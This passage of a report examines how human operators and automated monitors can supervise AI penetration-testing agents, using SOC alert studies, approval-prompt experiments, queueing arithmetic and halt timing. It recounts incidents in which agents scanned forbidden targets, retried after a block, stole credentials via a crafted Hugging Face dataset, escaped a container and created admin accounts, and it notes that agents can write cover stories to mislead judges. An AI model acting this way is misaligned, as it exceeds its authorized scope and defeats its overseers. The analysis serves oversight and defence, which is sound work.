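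Many of the alarms behind the 99% were what one interviewee called benign triggers, alerts that are technically correct but have a legitimate cause. For example, a rule may detect an outdated version of Java on hundreds of machines, but the company has decided to keep that version because an old system depends on it. Other alarms come from crude rules. One SOC has a customer that sells a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale matches a rule for SQL injection, because "drop table" is also the database command for deleting a table.

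This distinction may explain why the 18 SOC staff in an earlier interview study did not consider false positives a major problem. Analysts may not blame a tool for detecting what its rule describes, even though they still have to check the alert. A more accurate detector would not save them that work, because they need to know what the organization allows. In one SOC, analysts investigating a flood of unusual network traffic asked the networking team at the next desk, who knew nothing about it. Someone had installed a new security tool without telling either team.

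Authorized attack work produces benign triggers almost by definition. A penetration tester scans ports, guesses passwords and breaks into servers, so an alert on any of these is correct. But the client has agreed to all of it, so for an agent's operator the alert is a false alarm.

### What 14 million alerts contained

Yang and colleagues had 115 million network alerts from between 2018 and 2022, along with the SOC's reports on 227 successful attacks since 2002. Only 11 of those attacks fell within the period the alerts cover. With help from two of the SOC's analysts, the researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts raised from December 2020 onwards by cause:

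| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

Even the 0.01% overstates how common real attacks were, because all 1,114 alerts came from three attacks. The captured database server accounts for 1,101 of the alerts. In another of the attacks, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, which set off a single alert on a day with almost 25,000.

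Penetration testers and auditors hired by the SOC set off 2.7 million alerts, about 2,400 times as many as the successful attackers. These made up 38% of the benign triggers and 19% of all alerts in the period. Most came from scans for one widespread software flaw in early 2022. The researchers could identify these alerts because the SOC knew which addresses the testers used. Other tests were harder to recognize. The most persistent "attacker" in the blocking system's records, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test that system.

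The blocking system dealt with 45% of the alerts on its own. That left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine, or nearly 230 hours of work at one minute each. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate a single high-severity alert. A SOC with this many alerts has to leave most of them unread or find a way to dismiss them in bulk.

Four of the 11 intrusions still set off no relevant network alert, and the SOC learned of them from account owners, other staff or other tools. In three of these cases the intruder had taken only a little data or sent a few phishing emails. The fourth was cryptocurrency mining, and because the SOC found out about it, it could write a new rule, which caught the later miner.

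These numbers come from one research centre with an unusually open network, and they exclude alerts from security software on individual machines. They are good evidence of how benign triggers arise, but the percentages will differ elsewhere.

### Correct decisions without correct reasons

For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases from their own alarm records. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes. They had to decide whether each alarm indicated a real security problem and explain why.

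The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right, or 83%, but only 22 of those 60 came with a correct explanation. Another 35 had a wrong or vague explanation, and three had none. The 83% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the study classed four of the six alarms as false, so an analyst who dismissed all six would have scored 67%.

The easiest case was a benign trigger, a scheduled vulnerability scan that had set off port-scan alarms. All 12 analysts recognized it as harmless, and eight could explain why, because the SOC's asset database identified the machine as a scanner. In another case, a firewall rule allowed certain traffic from software developers. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed the alarm, but only one gave the right reason, and some confirmed they had decided by what felt normal.

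Intuition worked less well for an alarm about a machine that was trying to contact an attacker's control server, which three of the 12 analysts dismissed. One analyst justified a decision with "action was prevented, it is OK", but a blocked connection can mean that the machine is infected and will try again. OpenAI's blocked agent also tried again on 9 July.

Analysts often complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted good explanations. The analysts who explained best compared several log fields and checked them against the database. The study is small, and it prevented analysts from consulting each other, as they normally would. At the supercomputing centre, two or more analysts worked on 65% of the attacks that had records of who investigated them.

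The explanations matter because a decision to dismiss an alarm often affects later decisions. A colleague on the next shift may rely on it, or someone may turn it into a permanent exception. An agent's operator could be asked to name the line in the rules of engagement that permits the action behind the alarm. OpenAI's responders would have had trouble finding such a line for the port sweep of 27 June.

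### How rules change under pressure

When a rule produces too many alarms, someone usually changes it. For *Alert Alchemy* (2023), Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues interviewed 17 professionals who write or manage network detection rules. They found that SOCs judge a rule mostly by how many alerts and false positives it produces once in use. SOCs get barely any feedback about attacks a rule has missed, because they usually don't know about those attacks. Analysts deal with the alerts from a noisy rule every day, so the pressure is nearly always towards fewer alerts.

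One way to reduce the noise is to write better rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) discusses a rule that raises an alert on every web request containing a certain user agent, the text a program uses to identify itself. Some malware sends that text, but so does a harmless application. The paper suggests three improvements:

- matching something closer to the malicious action itself, which catches fewer variants
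- adding exceptions for known harmless software
- limiting the rule to one alert per machine within a set time

Limiting repeated alerts can make them harder to investigate if the software discards the details. At the supercomputing centre, the monitoring software records a scan of 200 machines as one alert and omits the list of machines. Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of the alerts. To identify more, they had to search separate connection logs, which the SOC deletes after two years. A harness could show an operator one alert for 50 similar calls and still store every call.

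Exceptions are quicker to write, but they tend to pile up. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organizations use. In one typical change, a rule about deleting important scheduled tasks fired whenever Microsoft's antivirus program upgraded itself. The maintainers changed the rule to ignore every deletion made by a machine's own account. This stopped the false alarms, but the exception covered far more than antivirus upgrades.

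Maintainers added exclusions like this 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. The study estimates that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Exclusions on rules that were the collection's only protection against a technique lasted about as long as exclusions on rules with backups, although there were only 71 of the former.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that people review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops it from firing. Whoever is dealing with noisy alerts also has an urgent reason to add an exclusion, but nobody is responsible for removing it later, which requires knowing why it was added.

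An old exclusion may still be valid, since a backup program that was legitimate three years ago probably still is. But an attacker could easily exploit many exclusions, since 64% of those based on a file's name or location would also cover a malicious program that had the right filename and no special rights. SigmaHQ is not a SOC, and its maintainers respond to reports from many different networks, so a team that knows its own systems might review exclusions more often.

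An operator is under the same pressure when an agent keeps triggering alerts on a harmless subdomain. The operator has one advantage, which is that every exception can expire when the engagement ends. Exceptions should also depend on something the agent can't choose. An exception for a confirmed address is safer than one for any path ending in .js, because an agent that controls a server can give a file any name.

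### Ranking alerts by risk

Risk-based alerting changes the order in which people read alerts without changing the rules. Each alert adds to a risk score for the machine or account involved. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic might each be harmless, but all three on one machine in a day may mean that malware is stealing data.

*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested risk-based alerting on eight sets of alerts. Each alert was scored on five properties: the severity its rule assigns, how many other alerts occurred around the same time on the same machine, how many different kinds there were, how rare the alert was, and whether it recurred at regular intervals. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no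 better than a random order. Combining all five properties gave an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone.

In the set with the smallest share of real alerts (44 of 9,186), the top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of them. Ranking by severity would have put about 29 there. An analyst would still have to read about 920 alerts to find those 43, so about 95% of the alerts read would be false.

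The ranking also works best with a delay of about half an hour, because the best version looks at alerts both before and after the one it is scoring. Using only earlier alerts reduced the average by 17%, to roughly 0.76, which is little better than ranking by severity alone. Uetz and colleagues consider this loss manageable for SOCs that need immediate results, but it would matter more to an operator deciding whether to stop an agent that is still running.

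Only one of the eight sets contained ordinary activity from a real company, and no analysts took part. Rarity by itself did not do significantly better than chance. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that three real attacks stood out for their rare combinations of alerts. But their score adds up the rarity of every different kind of alert on a machine, so it also rises with variety, which worked in the newer tests.

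Connecting alerts from different systems can also help. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large cloud company based on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. Detection of attacks that crossed several systems rose from 62% to 81% when a suspicious event also raised the risk scores of connected people, machines and services, with no more than ten false positives a day. The simulation had complete logs, which real companies rarely have. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's methods found the activity of a hired attack team within that limit only once.

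Risk-based alerting would probably rank the wrong things first if it were applied unchanged to a hacking agent. It assumes that attacks cause many alerts of different kinds, but an agent making good progress against a permitted server also causes them, while a single login to the forbidden payroll database might cause just one. The scores would be more useful if they counted only signs that the agent was leaving its scope. In June, for example, a port sweep of OpenAI's network, new administrator accounts on Artifactory and forbidden internet access might have looked more alarming together than the sweep did alone.

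### Language models as triage analysts

Language models can triage alerts in seconds, and they do it well when given the relevant evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 96% of alerts correctly in one dataset and 89% in another, although the second contained only 35 alerts.

The results are much worse when the model has to find the evidence itself. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of company logs and gave agents 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. The agent could search the logs before deciding whether to dismiss each alert or pass it to a person. They tested five common ways of organizing an agent's reasoning, and with each one the agents missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

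The agents often took an empty search result as evidence that nothing was wrong. When their searches found no surrounding activity, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, though an empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own decisions introduced more errors than it fixed. One form of review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

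Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which uses four agents. One decides what evidence is needed, another searches for it, a third challenges the proposed decision, and a fourth makes the final judgement or asks for more evidence. Dismissing an alert requires stronger evidence than passing it on to a person. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. About 95% of the alerts it sent were real.

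This test was easier than it looks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity in the sample. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. An analyst wouldn't know this in advance, but it makes AIDA's success less impressive and the failure of the five simpler approaches more surprising. The researchers had also designed AIDA after studying what went wrong on the same alerts.

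Canale's simulation let a model close alerts on its own. The model removed 90% of the false positives it saw, but it also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks it was shown, so no analyst would have learned of them. It missed more attacks when attackers wrote cover stories into fields they controlled, such as an innocent explanation for a suspicious job. Supervised agents can also write cover stories, since they produce much of the text that a judge reads.

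In the safer design, a fixed rule first sent alerts with a very high risk score straight to people, and the model could close the others only if it was highly confident. This system found 61% of attacks at 5.8 false positives a day, and the model missed none of the 25 attacks left to its judgement. On three new simulated networks, the system found 57% of attacks and the model missed four. The system detected only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had not used for tuning.

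These results come from simulations and replayed logs, like most of the research on automated triage. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a small share tested a system in a working SOC. But the finding that models miss things when they have to search is still relevant to agents, because a judge with access to the harness's record can start from the full sequence of calls. Whoever builds the monitor should attach the target's scope entry and the recent calls to each alert, and treat a failed search as a reason to ask a person.

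### Does this apply to supervising an agent?

The supercomputing centre's percentages don't apply to operators of AI agents. Its SOC was watching thousands of machines and 17,000 users for intruders, while an operator watches a few agents with a known task. Some of the reasons SOC staff struggle with alarms still apply to operators, but others apply much less.

An agent's operator has much more context than a SOC analyst. The analyst often has to find out whether odd activity has a legitimate explanation, which may mean asking someone in another department, while the operator has a written list of what is allowed. All 12 analysts in that study recognized the scheduled scan, which suggests that such a record can help a lot. The study's other cases suggest that it helps less if people have to look it up under time pressure. The operator also won't know everything about the client's network,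 such as whether the client moved a server to another company last week.

An agent's operator also sees more of the attacker's activity than a SOC does. A SOC must infer what an intruder is doing from traces, and four of the 11 intrusions at the supercomputing centre left no trace in its network alerts. A harness records every tool call, although not everything a call sets off on a compromised machine.

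Stopping an agent is also less disruptive than most actions a SOC can take. Alahmadi and colleagues report that most SOCs avoid automatic responses that could disrupt business. Before the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target, its security staff had switched off a tool's automatic deletion feature, which would have removed the malware. The tool still raised an alarm, but nobody acted on it.

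The supercomputing centre does block automatically, and about 39% of the alerts its system handled this way were benign triggers. It can tolerate that many because blocking a harmless outside scanner disrupts very little. A paused agent may lose its login session, but the pause rarely interrupts the client's business. An operator can therefore stop an agent on much weaker evidence than a SOC would need to shut down a company's web server.

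The attacker at the supercomputing centre was scanning other networks two minutes after breaking in, but the SOC took hours to respond. An agent that keeps running while its alerts wait in a similar queue could finish the engagement before anyone reads them. Operators therefore need some automatic pauses as well as a queue.

The biggest obstacle is that an agent's permitted actions look like attacks, so a SOC's usual rules would fire throughout a successful test. SOCs deal with this by filtering out alerts from known sources, as Yang and colleagues did with 2.7 million alerts from the hired testers' addresses. This is reasonable when the SOC trusts the testers to stay in scope, but it is the wrong method for supervising an agent, because it would discard every alert about the agent, including those about forbidden targets.

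OpenAI's responders may have made this mistake on 27 June, when they traced the port sweep to a hacking evaluation and let the run continue. During a test, the operator's rule and the client's own SOC should both check a scan's destination as well as its source. A scan from the agent's address to 10.0.5.12 needs no alert because the client agreed to it, but the same scan of 10.0.5.40, which the client did not agree to, should raise one immediately, even though its source is known.

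## How many approval requests can one operator judge?

An operator can approve every tool call before it runs, approve only the calls that a monitor flags, or watch the agents run and interrupt them if necessary. Nobody has published a comparison of these arrangements for hacking agents. In the best measurements, which come from programming and office work, people approved many of the harmful requests they saw.

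### Approving every action

For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of them were bad, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But by Anthropic's count, 62% of users have either told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands or used a mode that skips the prompts. In a small survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of a prompt, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

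Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers programming work and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so adding their refusals would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

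The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and had nothing of their own to lose. An operator who answers to a client has more reason to read each request. Anthropic also sells the product that did best in the comparison, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Even so, operators would have to be several times more attentive than these testers to match a moderately good classifier.

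People did better in shorter experiments with more violations. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those asked to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers given a bare approval prompt refused 45% of harmful requests, but they made only 12 decisions each, and half of the requests were harmful. An operator may see hundreds of requests in a day, nearly all of them permitted.

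### Why people stop reading

People get used to a prompt that is almost always harmless and start answering it without reading it, which psychologists call habituation. It affects some warnings more than others. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of more than 25 million browser warnings found that people clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, compared with about a quarter of its malware and phishing warnings.

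Attention also declines when people watch for something rare. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiments, volunteers watched a clock-like dial for two hours and reported each time the pointer made a double jump. After the first half hour, the share they caught fell by about ten percentage points.

Operators monitor a machine less closely when it is consistently reliable. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers monitor an automated system while doing other flight-simulator tasks. Volunteers caught about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied and about 33% when it was constant. An operator may therefore give an agent little scrutiny in the afternoon if it has behaved well all morning.

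*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes two further problems. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and they lose skills they no longer practise. A tester who has spent a year approving an agent's work may be slower to notice that a command does something odd.

### Approving only flagged actions

Sending people fewer requests should leave them more time and attention for each one. Yan tested this with a second group, in which a language model let eight of the 18 actions through and sent participants the other ten, including all seven oversteps. This group spent about 12 seconds on each request, against 8 in the group that saw everything, but blocked slightly fewer oversteps (53.9%). Yan's main tests did not compare these two groups directly, so the difference may be due to chance. The results show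 no sign that the filter improved people's decisions, although even 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

A third group wrote its own rules in advance and blocked only about 40% of oversteps. Participants set 81% of their rules to "ask", and approved two-thirds of those they were asked about. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since a traveller may decide that a $25 airport lounge pass is a good idea after all. An operator doesn't have that freedom, because only the client can agree to an attack it has forbidden.

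Some evidence favours filtering. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which sending selected cases to people caught about 15% more covert misbehaviour than reviewing every case, at a 1% false-positive rate.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. In one version, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer received all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer received only 64% of the actions. The simulation shows how more review could make a system less safe, but Turan assumed the rate of fatigue rather than measuring it in people. Anthropic's testers also got worse over time, but they started at 17%, far below the simulated reviewer's perfect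 start.

An operator can also overrule a monitor's correct alarms. Suppose 100 tool calls break the rules, and GLM-5.2, the cheaper of the two judges recommended in *ScopeJudge*, flags 87 of them. An operator who refuses 76% of those, the best rate in Hossain and colleagues' study, stops 66 violations. A harness that blocked every flagged call without asking would stop all 87. These figures come from different kinds of work, so the comparison is only a rough guide. But it suggests that operator review mainly helps by allowing permitted actions the monitor flagged by mistake, and that it also lets some real violations through.

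### How much work the requests create

Suppose an operator supervises ten agents that each make 60 tool calls an hour. If GLM-5.2 flags 13.3% of the calls, as it did in *ScopeJudge*, the operator gets about 80 requests an hour. At two minutes per request, each hour's requests take 160 minutes to review, which is full-time work for about 2.7 people.

| What people review | Requests an hour | People needed at 30 seconds each | People needed at two minutes each |
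|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 600 | 5 | 20 |
| Flagged calls, with violations as common as in *ScopeJudge* | 80 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Flagged calls, if 1% of calls are violations | 48 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The time per request matters as much as the number of requests. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study typically took 16 to 39 seconds, depending on how much information they had. At 30 seconds per request, one person could just about handle the flagged calls. But the study used short, invented office tasks, and SOC analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one serious alert. Two minutes is an assumed value between those times. In the last row, only about five of the 48 requests each hour would concern real violations.

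Requests also have to wait for one another. An operator who needs two minutes on average can decide 30 requests an hour. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from request to decision, in hours, is:

average time = 1 / (30 − requests arriving per hour)

| Requests an hour | Share of the hour the operator is busy | Average time to a decision | Requests that take more than ten minutes |
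|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 8% |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 37% |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 61% |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 85% |

Going from 24 to 29 requests an hour adds only a fifth to the work but makes the average wait six times as long, because an operator with almost no spare time can't catch up after a busy spell. In the earlier example, the agent's login session expired after ten minutes. At 24 requests an hour, more than a third of the decisions would come after the session had expired.

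The model assumes that:

- requests arrive at random and independently of one another
- decision times vary randomly around two minutes, with many short ones and a few long ones
- one operator answers requests in order and never takes a break
- the rate stays the same for long enough that the averages settle

Real alerts come in bursts, for example when an agent finds a new group of servers, which makes the waits longer. But the model also has requests arriving at the same rate however many are already waiting, whereas an agent that stops until it gets an answer sends no new ones, which shortens the waits. Three agents would produce 24 requests an hour if they never stopped. If each one pauses at every request, the average time to a decision falls to about three minutes, but each agent is idle for more than a quarter of the time.

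Ten agents produce 80 requests an hour, but one operator can answer only 30. If the harness only sends alerts and lets the agents continue, the backlog grows by about 50 requests an hour. If it pauses each agent until the operator answers, the operator can keep fewer than four of them running, because each working agent produces about eight requests an hour. The client is still paying for all ten, and the operator is under constant pressure to approve faster.

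A more precise monitor would help more than a faster operator. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff. At that rate, ten agents would cause two or three false alarms an hour. But the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of those misses, it identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Like Codex's auto-review, it was reviewing ordinary programming, not offensive security work.

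### What a request must show

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common kind of approval prompt in commercial products, which shows a single line of code, is also the least informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do. For example, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" approves whatever that script contains.

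Hossain and colleagues measured the value of better information by giving four groups of 20 people different versions of the same requests:

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
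| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. The sentence that combined them probably helped too, but with groups this small, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

The study focused on harm that isn't visible in the last step. In its main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine unless it also shows where the file's contents came from. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with or without the combined sentence.

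For an attack test, a useful request needs five parts. Suppose the agent in the invented engagement finds an employee's password in a file on the web server at 10.0.5.12 and wants to try it on a mail server at 10.0.5.20, which is also in the permitted range. A bare prompt would show a login command. A full request would look more like this:

| Part | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Target | The mail server at 10.0.5.20, on the client's list, and the name of the employee whose account it is |
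| Authorization | The clause that lets testers reuse passwords they find, and a note that no clause mentions staff email |
| Expected effect | One login, which will open the employee's mailbox |
| Reversibility | The agent can log out again, but nobody can undo the disclosure of any message it reads |
| Evidence | The two earlier calls in which the agent found and opened the file |

The missing clause is the most useful item because an operator who sees it knows to phone the client. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing gaps like this instead of treating missing information as safe. They also recommend quoting the original instructions word for word and checking again if the action changes after approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

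The harness should fill in these fields from its own records, not from the agent's account, because a confident summary can be wrong. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether people would notice. They report that *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster but also gave them false confidence.

### Grouping requests, rotating staff and planting tests

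The easiest way to reduce the load is to combine similar requests. If an agent wants to fetch 50 pages from one permitted server, the operator can approve them together. But one of the 50 might be different, such as a link that deletes a record when opened. The harness should group only calls with the same target, account and operation, and show any exceptions separately.

Operators can also approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests, so they seem to think harder about plans, though they may also be rejecting plans over taste rather than safety. An agent may not follow its plan, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that experienced developers sometimes treat a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do. In an attack test, the most important facts often turn up after the plan is approved, as the payroll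 password did.

Rotation lets a tired operator rest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it, and Mackworth's results suggest that shifts of intense watching should be short. But Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so rest alone would not have made them good reviewers. Each handover also takes time, because the new operator has to learn what the agents have done and which exceptions a colleague has granted.

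Planted test requests would at least show whether an operator is paying attention. The harness can show the operator a request for a forbidden action that it will never run, much as Anthropic's experiment did. The client can then measure the operator's catch rate, and the operator has more reason to expect violations because they appear more often. The estimate is imprecise until the operator has seen many planted requests. If an operator catches 10 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Planted requests can't give the operator missing information or more time, and a catch rate based on obvious fakes will overstate how well the operator handles subtle cases.

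### Do experienced users supervise better by interrupting?

An experienced operator might object that approving single steps is the wrong job for a person, and that people who know an agent well let it run, watch its overall direction and step in when something looks wrong.

Anthropic's research on how people use Claude Code gives some support to this argument, which predicts that experienced users will approve less and interrupt more. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. It also reports that, over the same span, interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

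But the figures don't show that these users catch more harmful actions. Users may interrupt to add a detail or because they've changed their minds. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the same research shows that they don't intervene much more often. An extract from the research in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that part of the shift may come from users changing the default settings to suit themselves.

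Experiments in which people supervise an agent have given mixed results. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight web tasks alone and eight while overseeing a browser agent, whose work they could let continue or skip. In Hossain and colleagues' summary, oversight helped people avoid manipulative web pages but narrowed their attention and took more mental effort. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent in a study of 48 people. Plan-based strategies led to fewer harmful actions, but did not make people much better at stopping those that occurred. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognized that a moment called for judgement.

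That is a serious problem in attack work, because going out of scope often looks like success. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed mistakes that caused a visible failure, but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. A forbidden login to the payroll database, for example, produces no error message and looks to the operator like an excellent result.

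Experience may not solve this either. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had secretly taken over. Only 8.6% noticed, and technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. Habitually sceptical people did better. Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt the work and be easy to check.

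Watching also gets harder with more agents. Ten agents making 60 calls an hour each produce one call every six seconds, and an operator reading about one agent isn't watching the other nine. The experienced users in Anthropic's figures were supervising their own projects and knew what they wanted, but an operator can't know a client's network that well.

Letting operators interrupt the agent is therefore a useful addition to automatic checks, but the evidence doesn't support relying on operators to notice violations. Interrupting works best when a tripwire alerts the operator to a particular call and shows why it may be out of scope. Even then, the agent has usually begun to act before the operator can respond, so how much a halt prevents depends on how quickly it takes effect.

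## Can a halt arrive in time, and what must it stop?

When a halt follows an alert, the delay between the violation and the halt has four parts:

- **Detection** lasts from the violation until a tripwire goes off.
- **Notification** lasts until someone who can act has seen the alert.
- **Decision** lasts until that person chooses to stop the agent.
- **Enforcement** lasts until the agent, and everything it has started, has stopped.

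At a steady pace, the number of actions in the meantime is:

actions before the halt = actions per minute × (detection + notification + decision + enforcement)

Suppose ten agents each make 60 tool calls an hour, or ten a minute in total. If detection takes one minute, notification 30 minutes, the decision 30 minutes and enforcement five minutes, the halt takes 66 minutes and the agents make 660 calls before they stop. A single agent would make 66 calls, more than the 49 in an average *ScopeJudge* run, so it would often finish before anyone stopped it. Paging someone within one minute instead of 30 would save 290 calls, while cutting detection from a minute to ten seconds would save about eight.

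Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* reports 17,613 recovered actions from the attack on the company, an average of about 160 an hour for all the agents together. The pace varied a lot. By noze's daily totals, an hour's delay in halting the agents would have allowed about 47 actions on 10 July and 320 the next day. The true rates were higher because Hugging Face could not recover every action.

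These counts measure an agent's opportunities to do harm better than the harm it does. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud service as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. But one uploaded file was enough to expose production passwords.

Slowing an agent down helps as much as responding faster, because halving either the rate or the delay halves the number of actions the agent can take before it is halted. Even at Escape's default limit of 20 web requests a second, an agent can send 72,000 requests during an hour's delay. A harness could also slow an agent sharply while an alert is waiting, which would interrupt legitimate work less than a full pause.

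### What a gate costs in waiting

A gate completes all four steps before the call runs, so it prevents any violation it recognizes, but every permitted call has to wait for the check. Address checks take almost no time, while a language-model judge may take seconds. OpenAI doesn't report how long auto-review takes, and *ScopeJudge* doesn't report times for its judges, so the table uses assumed times.

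| Time per check | Added to a run of 49 calls | Calls an hour from an agent that would otherwise make 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 49 seconds | 59 |
| 3 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 57 |
| 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 51 |

Even the slowest of these would slow most engagements only modestly. A few attacks depend on precise timing, such as those that need two requests to reach a server within milliseconds of each other. The agent can put both requests in one script, which the gate checks once before the script runs.

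An alert doesn't delay the agent, but the action that triggers it has already begun. That may be acceptable for a port scan, which the agent can stop partway through. An alert is poorly suited to publishing a malicious software package, because strangers may install it within minutes. An opinion article in CyberScoop makes the same criticism of the response at Hugging Face, where detection limited the damage but came after the attacker had taken private data and keys.

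A gate can't catch everything, so operators need alerts too. A gate should also alert them when it refuses something serious, because the agent may find a way around the refusal, as one did at OpenAI on 9 July.

### The timings of 11 and 19 July

At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a crafted dataset to Hugging Face. By OpenAI's timeline, a production machine opened the file at 04:38 and returned its own configuration, including passwords. At 05:04, 29 minutes after the upload, Hugging Face's credentials were on the agents' message board. The agents ran their first command on a production machine at 16:07.

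A halt would therefore have had three deadlines. It had to take effect within three minutes to keep the passwords from the first agent, which in practice means a gate, and within 29 minutes to keep them from the other agents. It had eleven and a half hours to prevent the first command, but by then it would have had to stop every agent that could read the board, because the others would still have had the passwords if it had stopped only the agent that uploaded the file.

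On 19 July, the agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and an alert did go off:

| Time after the alert | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The monitoring tool reports unusual identity requests |
| 2:40 | Agents steal cloud credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets |
| 3:56 | An agent gains full control of a machine outside its container |
| 4:45 | An agent creates an administrator account on Artifactory |
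| 5:34 | Responders begin stopping the runs |
| 12:52 | Responders delete that administrator account |

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on a Sunday, about five in the morning at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. OpenAI doesn't report when a person first read it. The delay may have come mostly from notifying someone or mostly from deciding whether to stop. A pager would fix slow notification, and a clearer rule for stopping might fix a slow decision. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* calls the critical measure "time to conviction", meaning how long defenders take to become sure that scattered signals amount to an attack.

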